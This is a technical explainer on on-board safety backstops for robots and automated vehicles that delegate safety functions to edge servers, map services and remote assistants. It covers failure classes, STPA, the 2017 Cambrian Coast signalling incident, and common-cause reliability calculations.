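# Local Safety Backstops for Functions That Robots and Vehicles Delegate to External Services

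## What it means to hand a safety function to an external service

A robot or automated vehicle delegates a safety function when it relies on something outside itself for work that keeps people from harm. A delivery robot may send its laser measurements to a nearby computer and get back a route. An automated car may learn about traffic around a blind corner from cameras on a lamp post. A driverless taxi that cannot classify a scene may send the pictures to a person in a control room. Engineers use the term "offloading" when the outside party only computes; "delegation" is broader. In each case, a machine that can hurt someone depends on a link, usually radio, that can fail or carry a wrong answer.

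### The basic terms

A safety function is a function whose loss or error can raise the risk of harm. Apfeld, Hauke and Otto (2015) take a similar definition from ISO 12100, the international standard on machine design, in *The SISTEMA Cookbook 6*, a guide from the German accident insurers' research institute. They argue that a usable description of a safety function has to name the event that triggers it, the reaction, and the part of the machine that can injure someone. In their example, opening a lathe's safety door in automatic mode brings one axis to a controlled stop within 800 milliseconds, and this happens about six times an hour.

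The lathe's door switch acts only when somebody opens the door, but much of what vehicles delegate runs continuously. A
 planner that chooses the vehicle's path is always working, and an error at any moment can steer the vehicle into someone. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a textbook chapter from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, defines functional safety by systems that respond to hazardous situations. It also includes control functions wherever safety depends on their continuous operation, as it does in many machines and in railway signalling. Path planning is a control function of this kind.

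The delegate is the service outside the machine that performs a safety function for it, and can be a computer, a data source or a person. The whole function rarely leaves the machine. A typical safety function runs from a sensor through decision logic to an actuator such as a brake. According to *Functional Safety & The Cloud*, an older blog article from the chip maker Analog Devices, the most likely arrangement is that the logic moves to the delegate while the sensor and actuator stay on the machine.

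A local enforcement layer, or backstop, is an on-board mechanism that can reject, limit or replace the delegate's output without the delegate's help. *eCAV* (2025), a platform for evaluating connected vehicles, includes an edge node (a computer close to the vehicles it serves) that calculates waypoints for several vehicles. The node tests the waypoints against the road layout and against one another before sending them out. This test is useful, but it is not a backstop because it depends on the delegate. A single fault or intruder in the node can corrupt both the plan and the test, and the test cannot catch waypoints that are corrupted on the way to the vehicle.

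Fallback is what the machine does once it stops relying on the delegate.

### How reliability is graded

Engineers rate how dependable a safety function must be using a safety integrity level, or SIL, from 1 (least strict) to 4. The levels come from IEC 61508, the general standard on the functional safety of electrical and programmable systems. For a function in continuous operation, each level corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour. The ranges below come from Lundteigen, with a conversion into years of non-stop running.

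| SIL | Dangerous failures per hour | Years of non-stop running per dangerous failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | about 11 to 110 |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | about 110 to 1,100 |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | about 1,100 to 11,000 |
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | about 11,000 to 110,000 |

These failure rates add up across a fleet. If 100 vehicles each run 5,000 hours a year (illustrative figures), they run 500,000 hours a year in total. A function at the weak end of SIL 1 could then fail dangerously five times a year somewhere in the fleet, and one at the weak end of SIL 3 could do so once in 20 years. A separate scale applies to functions that the machine needs less than once a year. It is based on the probability that the function fails when it has to act.

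A SIL applies to a complete function rather than a component, and it involves more than a failure rate. Higher levels bring stricter rules for redundancy, software and working procedures, partly because, as Lundteigen points out, the calculated rates omit some kinds of failure. Software failures are the obvious example. Analog Devices classes them all as design errors, which always cause a failure when the right circumstances arise. Most delegates consist largely of software, so a designer needs to know more than the servers' hourly failure rate.

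The current Edition 2 of IEC 61508 dates from 2010, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected date for Edition 3. Road vehicles have their own derived standard, ISO 26262, which uses grades A to D in place of the four SILs.

### Four things a machine can delegate

When a machine delegates computation, it has the facts and a method, but an external processor does the calculation. *A Generic Service-Oriented Function Offloading Framework for Connected Automated Vehicles* (Dehler and Buchholz, 2026) describes a test of this at Ulm University with an automated Mercedes. Near a suburban junction, the car sent a description of its surroundings over a 5G mobile network to an edge server. The server sent back trajectories, which specify where the car should be at each moment over the next stretch of road.

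A machine may rely on an external service for information it lacks. For example, sensors mounted on infrastructure can report road users that a vehicle's own sensors miss. *Multi-Staged Framework for Safety Analysis of Offloaded Services in Distributed Intelligent Transportation Systems* (Dehler, Schumann and colleagues, 2026) uses such sensors to track objects around a car, and also has the car look up map data stored on remote devices.

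A machine may also need help with judgement, when it has a good picture but no reliable way to tell what it shows. Analog Devices describes a hypothetical factory robot whose depth camera sends images to the cloud. A processor there works out whether an object near the robot is a person or a support pillar, and which way a person is walking, and then sends a stop command if necessary. A human can also make this kind of judgement.

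Railways are a familiar example of delegating permission to move. Under radio-based signalling, a train may run only as far as a control centre has authorised, and if no new authority arrives, it has to stop before the old one ends. Even a train with all the computing power and sensors it needs must have this permission, because only the centre has the information about which other trains are entitled to use the track. Lundteigen notes that many railway signalling functions meet SIL 4, a level that some other industries rule out as unrealistic.

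Real services mix computation and information. The Ulm server, for example, can draw on sensors at the junction as well as the car's own data. If the server plans a swerve round a cyclist whom the car's sensors cannot yet detect, an on-board check that uses only the car's own data could reject a correct trajectory.

### Why designers delegate

Robots and vehicles usually delegate a function because their computing power and battery capacity are limited. Dehler and Buchholz found that a car's on-board planner, when active, used on average 116 per cent of one processor core. When a server did the planning instead, the inactive planner and the software that managed the exchange together used about 31 per cent of a core. The reduction is small for that car, whose processor has 64 cores. Dehler and Buchholz treat processor load as a guide to energy use and did not measure the battery itself. They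 also acknowledge that the cars and the server together compute more than the cars would alone.

The argument is stronger for small machines. *Safety-Critical Edge Robotics Architecture with Bounded End-to-End Latency* (Gala, Maia and colleagues, 2024) describes a wheeled robot that finds its position indoors by testing many guesses, for example 10,000, against each laser scan. The guesses are independent, so a server can test many at once, while the robot's single-core microcontroller cannot. The robot would send less than 6 kilobytes per scan and receive a movement command. The paper proposes leaving out the second, more powerful computer that the robot would otherwise carry, which would make the robot smaller, lighter and cheaper. The microcontroller would still handle emergency halting.

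Other external services provide information that no on-board processor could compute, however fast. The edge node in *eCAV* can share what one vehicle detects with others that have no line of sight to it. In the factory example from Analog Devices, a cloud service that combined sensor data from the whole floor might establish that only three operators were working and that all three were elsewhere.

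A vehicle may need a person's help when its software can't confidently classify a scene, such as a traffic officer waving vehicles through a red light or a mattress lying across half a lane. In remote assistance, a distant person supplies information or advice while the vehicle keeps driving itself, whereas in remote driving that person steers and brakes.

Despite these gains, delegation lengthens response time, the time from an event to the machine's reaction, because it adds a wireless round trip. At 50 km/h, a vehicle travels another 1.4 metres for every tenth of a second added to its response time. In *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services*, Dehler, Thakur and Buchholz (2026) let a car use the remote planner freely only while its distances to other vehicles would be safe even with the longer response time. When the margin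 shrinks, the car first prepares its own planner and then switches to it.

How much delay a function can tolerate largely determines where it can run. *Towards Efficient and Secure Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Systems* (Ali, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) reviews research from 2012 to 2026 and finds the case for cloud help most convincing for long-horizon, data-heavy work and for coordinating many machines. It concludes that fast safety-critical control usually needs an authority on the machine or at the edge.

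### What the on-board layer has to do

A backstop has three separate jobs, and a design can do one well while neglecting the others.

A timing check tests whether a message arrived, is fresh, is intact and comes from the right sender. In the Ulm trials, Dehler and Buchholz set two limits: a trajectory could be at most 50 milliseconds old on arrival, and at most 100 milliseconds could pass between one trajectory and the next. The connection broke the 50-millisecond limit in 2 of the 15 test drives, even though the average delay was only 12 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 3. A low average delay therefore does not show that a connection will stay within its limit.

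A content check tests whether the content of a valid message is safe to act on. It guards against the wrong-answer failure, in which the delegate sends a punctual, well-formed message with dangerous content, such as a trajectory that arrives in 12 milliseconds but passes through a parked van. Dehler and colleagues' multi-staged framework therefore compares each remote trajectory with the road boundaries in the car's own map and uses the car's own sensor data to check for collisions.

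A backstop must also act when a check fails, so an alarm with no authority over the brakes or steering does not count. The same framework ends all remote services at once, starts their on-board counterparts and enforces a waiting period before the car may delegate again, so that it does not immediately return to the same fault. Other designs limit the output instead of replacing it, for instance by capping a speed. Some, such as the Simplex architecture, keep a simpler trusted controller ready to take over.

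### When stopping is enough

A machine is fail-safe if stopping is enough to make it safe. The classic method is to cut the power. Apfeld and colleagues explain that the machine then usually reaches the safe state even if the fault is itself a power failure. European law applies the same idea to radio control. According to Lundteigen's *Machine Safety* (2026), the EU's Machinery Directive requires a machine with a wireless control device to stop automatically when the correct signal does not arrive. A new Machinery Regulation, which adds rules on autonomous machines and artificial intelligence, replaces the directive on 20 January 2027. Road vehicles come under separate type-approval law.

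A machine is fail-operational if it has to keep working after a fault, at least for a while. The closest formal term is fault tolerance, which Schneider Electric, in a glossary that follows the process-industry standard IEC 61511-1, defines as the ability to keep performing a required function despite faults or errors. The distinction between fail-operational machines and those that can simply stop is not always clear. Even a lathe may need its motor and controller to keep working during a controlled stop, because a heavy part would spin for too long if the power were just cut.

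Vehicles need some of both. At 50 km/h, with braking at 3 metres per second squared (an illustrative figure), a vehicle takes about 4.6 seconds and 32 metres to stop. While it stops, its brakes and steering have to work, and it needs some idea of where the lane goes. Where it stops also matters, as outages that left robotaxis standing in traffic have shown. A minimal-risk manoeuvre, such as pulling over, brings an automated vehicle to the least dangerous condition it can reach, and the vehicle must still partly work to carry it out.

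The more a machine must be able to do alone, the less equipment a designer can leave out by delegating. The Ulm car kept a complete planner on board and went back to it in the two drives with late trajectories, apparently without the passengers noticing. A car built this way saves processor time but no hardware. The indoor robot of Gala and colleagues can leave out its stronger computer because a robot that halts in a corridor is usually harmless.

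### The example: a driverless shuttle

As an example, an electric driverless shuttle carries passengers on a fixed route through a town at up to 50 km/h. The shuttle is invented and all its figures are illustrative. Its cameras, laser scanners, steering and brakes are on board, but it relies on three external services.

A roadside edge server plans the shuttle's trajectories and sends a new one several times a second. This is delegated computation, and also delegated information if the server uses roadside sensors. A map service supplies only information, such as a temporary speed limit of 30 km/h past roadworks. When the shuttle meets a scene it cannot classify, it stops or slows and sends pictures to a remote assistant. The assistant contributes judgement, and might reply that the object ahead is an empty cardboard box and that the shuttle can pass. If the shuttle waits for the answer before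 it moves, the answer also works as permission to move, whether or not the designers thought of it that way.

Each service can endanger someone even when every message arrives on time. The server can plan a path through a pedestrian, the map service can send a speed limit of 50 where the actual limit is 30, and the assistant can mistake a crouching child for a box.

Dehler and colleagues, in their work on the multi-staged framework, hold that vehicles will always need a local safety check because no amount of security can rule out every attack. Analog Devices points out that if a simple on-board checker keeps the cloud's conclusions within a safe limit, the checker is the main guarantor of safety and, strictly speaking, the safety function never left the machine. Such a check may be achievable for the shuttle's trajectories, because its own sensors can detect many obstacles in the planned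 path. But those sensors may offer no evidence about a speed limit that changed an hour ago, and a check on the assistant's answer would have to rely on the same perception that failed to classify the scene. Whether the shuttle needs an on-board backstop therefore has to be decided separately for the planner, the map service and the assistant.

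## Listing what has been delegated and how each service can fail

Designers need a complete list of delegated functions before they can decide which ones need a backstop. Tracing each hazard back to the services that could cause it works better than listing suppliers or network connections, because those lists leave out how each service could hurt someone.

### Tracing each hazard to its outside inputs

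The procedure has five steps.

1. Write down the hazards as states of the whole machine. For a remotely driven car, Hoffmann and Diermeyer (2021), in *Systems-Theoretic Safety Assessment of Teleoperated Road Vehicles*, used four: it fails to keep a safe distance from nearby objects, leaves its lane, breaks traffic law, or exceeds the speed or forces that are safe for the conditions.
2. For each hazard, list the on-board commands that can cause or prevent it, such as braking, steering, accelerating and opening the doors.
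3. Trace back everything that influences each command until the trail ends at an on-board sensor or leaves the machine. Each point where it leaves is an outside input. Stored maps, settings and software updates count too, even if they arrived weeks ago.
4. Ask what happens if the input is missing and what happens if it is wrong. If either can lead to a hazard, the machine has delegated a safety function, whatever the supplier calls it.
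5. Repeat the tracing for every check, and for every display that people rely on. A check that gets its data from the service it is checking can fail along with that service.

Tracing the inputs to the shuttle's accelerator turns up the edge server's trajectory and the map service's speed limit, which the shuttle's designers already know about. It also turns up inputs that may not be on any list of safety functions. The shuttle uses its clock to judge how old a trajectory is, and it may set that clock from a network time signal. It may receive corrections to its satellite position from a commercial service, and an error of 2 metres (an illustrative figure) could put it in the oncoming lane. A depot computer may load the file that specifies how hard the shuttle can brake.

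*Safety of Fog-based Industrial Automation Systems* (Desai and Punnekkat, 2019) lists similar dependencies for factory robots that use nearby servers. Poor clock synchronisation can make a robot miss a safety deadline, and a server that filters sensor data to save capacity can discard safety-relevant data. These are possible threats rather than recorded incidents, but they are useful prompts for step 3.

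An input belongs on the list even if it already has a safeguard. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains that, in the worst case, the safeguard may not work or may not be enough.

The list should also record when the machine uses each service, because even a service used for only a few minutes a week can be unsafe to lose during those minutes. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated vehicle that calls a remote operator to guide it through roadworks that its own software cannot handle. If the connection degrades halfway through, the operator can no longer control the vehicle properly. The software is also outside the conditions it was designed for, so it may be unable to carry out a minimal-risk manoeuvre.

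### Six ways a service can fail

The simplest failure is that the service doesn't respond. The machine can detect this with its own clock, although it usually can't tell whether the server has crashed or the machine has lost radio coverage. Silence indicates a failure only if the service would otherwise have sent something. If a map service sends a message only when a speed limit changes, a week of silence may mean either that nothing has changed or that the service has stopped working.

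A service can fail by answering too late, even if the answer is correct. The delay includes both the service's computing time and the radio exchange. A machine can measure the total by timing each request and its reply, but it cannot easily determine which part was slow. A remote driver adds more sources of delay. Hoffmann and Diermeyer identify separate delays in the camera and video encoding, in the network, and in the operator's reaction. They also cite earlier studies in which variable delay impaired driving more than constant delay did.

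An outdated answer arrives on time but describes an earlier state of the world. Suppose the edge server takes 20 milliseconds to plan a trajectory but uses a roadside camera image that is two seconds old (illustrative figures). A car at 50 km/h has moved 28 metres since the camera took the image, yet the trajectory has a current timestamp. The shuttle can detect the problem only if the message also gives the time of the oldest observation used to plan the trajectory.

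A corrupted answer has changed in transit, and a forged one comes from someone other than the delegate. Hoffmann and Diermeyer list a network that inserts wrong information or changes the order of information as one cause of accidents. Integrity and sender checks can expose most such messages, but not those from an intruder who controls the server, because that intruder can sign a dangerous message with the proper key.

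The result is then a wrong-answer failure, which a software error or an honest mistake can also produce. The machine can detect it only if it has independent evidence about the same thing. In Dehler and colleagues' multi-staged framework, a car compares a server's list of nearby objects with detections from its own sensors. If the server reports an object within sensor range and the car has no matching detection, the object may not exist. It is more dangerous, and harder to recognise, when the server omits a real object. A detection that is missing from the server's list could be a pedestrian, but it could also be noise, which detectors produce all the time. To tell the two apart, the car would have to track objects itself, which is the work it had delegated. The framework therefore leaves missing objects to its collision check on the planned trajectory.

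A single machine can detect overload only as a late or missing answer. Overload should still be listed separately from those failures because it affects all users at once, often when a single event makes them all need the service. In December 2025, for example, a power cut in San Francisco caused a surge of robotaxi requests for help. A shuttle can measure its own growing wait, but it can't detect that 40 others are also waiting unless the service tells it. An analysis of one vehicle and one server will therefore miss this failure. Desai and Punnekkat recommend guaranteeing capacity for safety-critical functions even when other work overloads the system.

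### Using STPA to connect failures to harm

These classes describe what can happen to a message, but the same failure can be harmless for one command and deadly for another. Teams can use hazard-analysis methods to check each combination of failure and command systematically. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team applies guide words such as "no", "more", "late" and "other than" to each flow in a design. For a machine with only a few types of message, the six classes can serve as the guide words.

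System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is better suited to services that involve people or several interacting computers. It treats an accident as a failure of control, so it can find accidents in which no component breaks. Analysts first define the losses and hazards, then draw the system as a set of control loops, with commands going one way and feedback the other. They then ask how each command could be unsafe, and finally look for what could cause that.

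Leveson and Thomas list four ways a command can be unsafe: not giving it causes a hazard; giving it causes a hazard; it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order; or it lasts too long or stops too soon. Each entry must state the context in which the command is unsafe, because engineers would never include a command that was always dangerous.

The remote assistant's permission for the shuttle to pass an object, for example, can fail in several ways. If it never comes, the shuttle may stay in a live traffic lane. If the assistant gives it while a child is crouching behind the object, the shuttle may hit the child. It may come too late, when someone has stepped into the lane since the shuttle sent its pictures. It may also stay valid too long, so that the shuttle acts on it again after stopping for another reason.

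The analyst then asks why the assistant might give permission at the wrong moment. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) suggests building these explanations as a chain in which the controller wrongly believes something because the feedback was incorrect, and the feedback was incorrect because, say, a sensor failed. For the shuttle, the assistant might believe the lane is clear because the picture is eight seconds old (an illustrative figure), and the picture might be old because the video link stored it during a gap in coverage. The analyst now has two design requirements: every permission must refer to a particular picture, and every permission must expire.

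Designers may disagree about whether to label the assistant's reply in the drawing as a command or only as information. Leveson and Thomas say that this kind of mislabelling usually makes little difference, because the search for causes also covers missing, late and incorrect information.

The main drawback of STPA is the number of results it produces. Hoffmann and Diermeyer found 17 ways in which a remote driver's brake command could be unsafe. For one of them, failing to brake for an object ahead, they found 27 possible causes, including distraction, dirt on the camera lens, a wrongly calibrated camera view and poor training. Three were network faults: no connection, lost data, and wrong or reordered data. Network delay appeared only when they analysed brake commands that came too late, which is a good reason to analyse all four kinds of unsafe command. STPA also gives no failure rates,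 so it cannot show whether a service is reliable enough.

### The Cambrian Coast line, 20 October 2017

An incident on a Welsh railway shows how feedback can mislead people into giving an unsafe permission. Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch describes it in *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019).

The Cambrian lines have no lineside signals. Since 2011 a control centre at Machynlleth has sent each train its authority to move and its maximum speeds by radio. A screen shows the driver the permitted speed, and on-board equipment supervises the train's speed. The equipment depends on the centre for the permanent and temporary speed limits it enforces.

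At the centre, a computer called the radio block centre sent trains their movement authorities. A separate system, GEST, took temporary speed restrictions from the signallers, passed them to the radio block centre and displayed those in force. The radio block centre kept permanent speed limits through a restart but lost the temporary ones, so GEST had to send them again each time. In October 2017 there were seven temporary restrictions, all on the coast line, to give people at level crossings enough time to see an approaching train.

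Just after 23:00 on 19 October, a train requested a stretch of track that it had already released to another train. The radio block centre restarted itself, which its programmers had made the safe response to such conflicts. Such restarts happened 10 to 12 times a year. This time GEST did not send the restrictions, because part of its software had stopped, probably after reading corrupted data. The stopped part linked two others, one exchanging data with the radio block centre and the other with the signallers' terminal. Those two kept sending messages every half second to confirm that their connections worked, so no alarm sounded.

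The stopped software was also responsible for updating the terminal, which therefore kept showing the restrictions from before the restart, with green flags marking them as loaded. Signallers had to compare this display with a printed list before releasing the trains. The two matched, and normal service resumed at about 23:19.

The signs of trouble were faint. After a normal restart the green flags came back one at a time, but after this one they would all have reappeared together, which nobody had asked the signallers to watch for. An error message would also have appeared briefly on a screen in an equipment room where no one normally worked.

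The next morning, the drivers of the first three trains over the affected line reported no problem. The fourth train, the 08:52 from Machynlleth to Pwllheli, went through a 30 km/h restriction at about 80 km/h on the approach to a level crossing between Barmouth and Llanaber, at about 10:02. There was no accident. The driver then reported a fault with the information on the cab screen, and a technician found that the centre was not sending temporary restrictions to any train. Several restarts did not fix the problem, so staff deleted the stored data, entered the restrictions by hand and sent out a test train to confirm them. Normal operation resumed at 15:50. The recovery work destroyed records that could have confirmed the cause.

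#### Why the safety check failed

European requirements called for SIL 4 protection against trains exceeding the permitted speed, with no exception for temporary restrictions. The supplier, Ansaldo STS, had designed GEST only to SIL 2 and intended the signallers' visual check to make up the difference. That could work only if the display was independent of the process that loaded the restrictions. But both relied on the same software, and when it stopped, this common-cause failure disabled the protection and misled the signallers checking it.

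The hazard log contained a requirement that the display always agree with the radio block centre, but the specifications never called for separate data paths, and the tests did not cover a stopped program. RAIB could not establish why the hazard analysis missed the shared software. The safety case also relied on documents for a French high-speed line that was still under development. The French project later moved its temporary restrictions into memory that survived a restart, which happened to remove the flaw, but nobody made the same change in Wales.

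Britain's HS1 high-speed line handles restarts differently. According to HS1's account, reproduced in a letter from the rail regulator (Stewart, 2024), its trackside safety computers keep their temporary restrictions if the control system restarts. If one of those computers restarts, it automatically applies all the remotely controlled protections in its area. Missing data therefore leads to more restriction, whereas the Cambrian radio block centre treated an empty list as meaning no restrictions.

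#### What became of the recommendations

RAIB made five recommendations. Network Rail, which owns the line, was to write a mandatory procedure for buying safety-critical software, improve how the industry learns from software failures, and make sure staff save data after a failure. Hitachi STS, which had absorbed Ansaldo STS, was to review its safety processes and provide a SIL 4 solution for restoring the restrictions.

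Progress was slow. In December 2020, the rail regulator listed only Hitachi's process review as implemented (ORR, 2020). It added the data-saving procedure the following year (ORR, 2021). RAIB's *Recommendation(s) Status* (2023) lists the purchasing procedure as closed too, but the industry learning and the technical solution as still open. Those two closed in March 2024. Stewart reports that the radio block centre now keeps temporary restrictions in memory that survives a restart, and that Network Rail began using this version in May 2022, more than four years after the incident. Until then, staff made extra checks after every restart and checked daily that the centre was sending the restrictions. Tests showed that the original failure could no longer occur, but the case for the new software rests mainly on compliance with development standards, because ordinary testing cannot guarantee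 how software will behave.

#### What the trains could and could not check

Nothing in RAIB's account suggests that the trains' own equipment was faulty. It supervised the speed limit it had received, which was wrong because its data came from the failed service. On-board supervision of this kind is a backstop against a driver who goes too fast, but not against a wrong limit, because it relies on the external service to supply the limit.

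The drivers had independent information from weekly notices, which listed the temporary restrictions. The railway's rules required them to report any restrictions missing from the screen, but only one driver in four reported the problem. RAIB warns that staff rely heavily on the displayed speed, which may override what they remember from the notices. A driverless shuttle would lack even this safeguard unless its designers gave it a second source for speed limits.

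### The shuttle's three delegates

The table applies the six failure classes to the shuttle, with illustrative entries. The map service does the simplest job, but its mistakes are the hardest for the shuttle to detect. Many of the entries about delay hold only if the shuttle's clock is right, so the network time signal belongs on the list as a fourth delegated service.

| Failure | Edge server: trajectories | Map service: speed limits | Remote assistant: judging a scene |
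|---|---|---|---|
| No answer | Trajectories stop. The shuttle notices within a fraction of a second. | No update arrives. The shuttle notices only if the service also sends regular "no change" messages. | The shuttle waits, perhaps in a live lane. It cannot tell a careful assistant from an absent one. |
| Late answer | Other road users have moved by the time a trajectory arrives. Timestamps reveal the delay. | A 30 km/h limit arrives after the shuttle has entered the roadworks. The shuttle learns of the delay only then. | Permission arrives after the scene has changed. The shuttle can measure the time since it sent the pictures. |
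| Outdated answer | A new trajectory relies on an old camera image. The shuttle notices only if the message gives the image's age. | The service repeats yesterday's 50 km/h limit. The message looks valid, though a camera might read a roadside sign. | The assistant judges a frozen picture. The shuttle can notice if the reply identifies the picture. |
| Corrupted or forged answer | Interference or an intruder moves a waypoint. Message checks reveal it unless the intruder controls the server. | An intruder sends a false limit. Message checks reveal it unless the intruder controls the service. | An intruder poses as the assistant, or a reply reaches the wrong shuttle. Sender checks and request numbers reveal these errors. |
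| Wrong-answer failure | The path runs through a pedestrian. The shuttle can notice if its own sensors detect the pedestrian. | The service sends 50 km/h where 30 applies. Often nothing on board contradicts it. | The assistant mistakes a crouching child for a box. The shuttle detects an object but has already failed to classify it. |
| Overload | Every shuttle near a busy junction gets late trajectories. Each observes only its own delay. | After an outage, the whole fleet requests new map data. A shuttle can notice missing entries if it knows how many to expect. | A power cut disables traffic lights and the whole fleet asks for help. Each shuttle observes only a long wait. |

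## Calculating how a service's worst failures limit the whole system

A list of failures shows how each service could hurt someone. To work out how often that would happen, a designer also needs to know how often the service fails dangerously, how often the backstop misses the failure, and how far the two tend to coincide. Teams can usually estimate the first two, but the third is much harder to measure and can change the result a thousandfold.

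### Combining two failure probabilities

A demand is an occasion when a machine needs a safety function to avoid hurting someone. For example, if a pedestrian steps in front of the shuttle, the shuttle needs a trajectory that avoids them. Let p be the chance that the delegate fails dangerously on a demand, and q the chance that the backstop would miss a dangerous failure on that demand.

Without a backstop, the system fails with probability p. With one, it fails only if the delegate fails and the backstop misses the failure on the same demand. The probability of this is p times the probability that the backstop misses when the delegate has failed. If a miss is no more or less likely then than usual, the second probability is q, and the system fails with probability pq.

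If the designer doesn't know how the two failures are related, p and q still limit the probability that the system fails. The two failures can't happen together more often than the rarer one happens, so the system fails with a probability of at most min(p, q). The probability that at least one failure happens is p + q minus the probability of both. Since this can't exceed 1, the probability of both is at least p + q − 1, or zero if that is negative. For any reasonably reliable equipment it is negative, so the lower limit is zero and doesn't help the designer.

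| Situation | Chance of system failure per demand | With p = 10⁻³ and q = 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| No backstop | p | 10⁻³ |
| Backstop, independent failures | pq | 10⁻⁷ |
| Backstop, unknown dependence | max(0, p + q − 1) to min(p, q) | 0 to 10⁻⁴ |

Over ten million demands, the delegate fails on 10,000, and the backstop would be unable to catch a failure on 1,000. If the two groups are unrelated, they share about one demand. In the worst case, all 1,000 of the backstop's lapses fall among the delegate's 10,000 failures. The backstop then misses one in ten of the delegate's failures, although tests on ordinary demands would correctly put its miss rate at one in 10,000.

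Real systems often fall between these two cases, because some demands are hard for both the server and the backstop. Suppose, with illustrative figures, that 1 per cent of the shuttle's demands occur in heavy rain. In heavy rain the server fails on 10 per cent of demands and the backstop misses on 1 per cent, and neither fails at other times. The overall rates p and q are still 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁴. But the system fails on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁵ of demands, which is 100 times the product pq, even though the two fail independently during heavy rain.

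Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, explain that because of this variation in difficulty, we cannot assume that separately developed programs fail independently. Several careful experiments have confirmed this. They add that a second program can still help a great deal on average, but that there is little evidence on how much it helps in any particular system.

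### A limit that holds however bad the delegate is

The upper limit min(p, q) is at most q, whatever p is. If the backstop misses on at most one demand in 10,000, the system fails on at most one demand in 10,000, even if a bad update ruins the planner or an intruder takes over the server and p rises to 1. A designer who can prove a bound on q therefore doesn't need to know much about the delegate. This is valuable when another company runs the service and changes it without notice.

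The first of the limit's two conditions is that the miss rate q must hold for every output the delegate might send, not just typical ones. If testers feed the shuttle's collision check a million faulty trajectories from ordinary software errors and it misses 100, that supports a q of 10⁻⁴ for ordinary errors. But an intruder who knows which trajectories get through can send only those, making the miss rate 1. A mathematical proof that the check rejects every trajectory of a certain kind does not have this weakness.

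Second, the limit applies only to failures that the backstop covers. Suppose the shuttle's motor controller caps its speed at 50 km/h. Engineers might well prove that this simple cap works, and it limits the harm from any command to go faster. But it does not block a command to drive at 50 km/h where the speed limit is 30 km/h. The trains on the Cambrian Coast line had the same gap, because their equipment enforced whatever speed limit it received.

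The calculation should therefore split p into a covered part and an uncovered part, and add the uncovered part in full:

system failure ≤ min(p covered, q) + p uncovered

If, for illustration, 2 per cent of the delegate's dangerous failures are uncovered and p is 10⁻³, the uncovered failures contribute 2 × 10⁻⁵ per demand. With independent failures, the covered 98 per cent contribute only about 10⁻⁷. The uncovered failures then account for nearly all of the risk, so reducing q further would barely lower the total. Their contribution also has no cap, and it rises tenfold if p does.

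### Shared causes and the beta factor

Counting dangerous failures per hour is more natural for a delegate that runs continuously. Engineers often allow for common-cause failure with the beta-factor model, which splits a component's failure rate λ into an independent part, (1 − β)λ, and a part with a shared cause, βλ (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015, *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*).

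Suppose the delegate has 10⁻⁴ dangerous failures an hour, the backstop misses one failure in 1,000, and 5 per cent of the delegate's dangerous failures have a cause that also disables the backstop (illustrative figures). Multiplying the first two numbers gives 10⁻⁷ an hour. Including the shared cause gives

(0.95 × 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³) + (0.05 × 10⁻⁴) ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁶ an hour.

That is about 50 times worse, and it moves the function from the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3 down to SIL 1. A fleet that runs 500,000 hours a year would have two or three dangerous failures a year instead of one in 20 years. Nearly all of the total failure rate comes from the shared cause, so halving β would nearly halve it, while making the backstop a thousand times better would reduce it by less than 2 per cent.

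β is usually defined for a pair of similar components, such as two valves. A server and an on-board check are not similar, so a designer who applies the model to them has to specify which component's failures β is a fraction of. Here, β is a fraction of the delegate's failures.

Five per cent may also be too low. Hauge and colleagues reviewed some 12,000 maintenance notifications from six Norwegian oil and gas installations and suggested values of β from 11 per cent for pressure safety valves to 20 per cent for fire dampers. The industry's 2013 handbook had used 5 to 7 per cent. The results varied a lot between installations, and some had no common-cause failures for certain equipment. SINTEF, the Norwegian research institute behind the review, has since updated the values in its *PDS data handbook* (2021), using much more operating data. None of these figures can be applied directly to a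 shuttle and its server. But if engineers underestimated β by a factor of two or more for valves and detectors, which they know well, there is little reason to trust a low guess for a new kind of service.

A better approach is to look for shared causes directly. Hauge and colleagues distinguish the root cause of a failure from the coupling factor that exposes several components to it. For example, sand in a pipe is a root cause, and placing two similar valves in that pipe is a coupling factor. For the shuttle, the root cause could be a misplaced kerb in a map, and the coupling factor would be loading that map onto both the server and the shuttle. The designer can correct the map or give the shuttle a second source of information about the road edge.

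Some shared causes of failure are shared components, which the calculation should include separately. On one installation, several emergency shutdown valves closed too slowly during a fire. One hydraulic unit powered them all, and staff had recently overhauled it, probably leaving air in the lines. Hauge and colleagues say analysts should ideally model such a unit as a separate source of failure. The shuttle's timing check similarly depends on a shared component, the network time signal.

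Adding layers does not solve the problem if they share a weakness. ONR's *Redundancy, Diversity, Segregation and Layout of Structures, Systems and Components* (2023), a guide for inspectors at Britain's nuclear regulator, warns that redundancy can raise the reliability a designer claims only up to a limit. The guide calls for a common-cause cut-off to set that limit, with reasons for the chosen value.

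### When the delegate and the backstop are both AI models

Shared causes are a particular concern if both the delegate and the backstop rely on trained neural networks. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic studied this in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help...?* (2021). They measured how far the errors of two networks coincide using the correlation ρ, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always occur together. If each network fails with the same small probability p, both fail with a probability of about

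ρp + p².

With a failure correlation of 0.01, a second network reduces the probability of failure by a factor of at most about 100, however small each network's failure probability p is. If the two failure probabilities differ, the highest possible correlation is below 1. For a delegate with p = 10⁻³ and a backstop with q = 10⁻⁴, it is about 0.32, and at that correlation every backstop failure coincides with a delegate failure.

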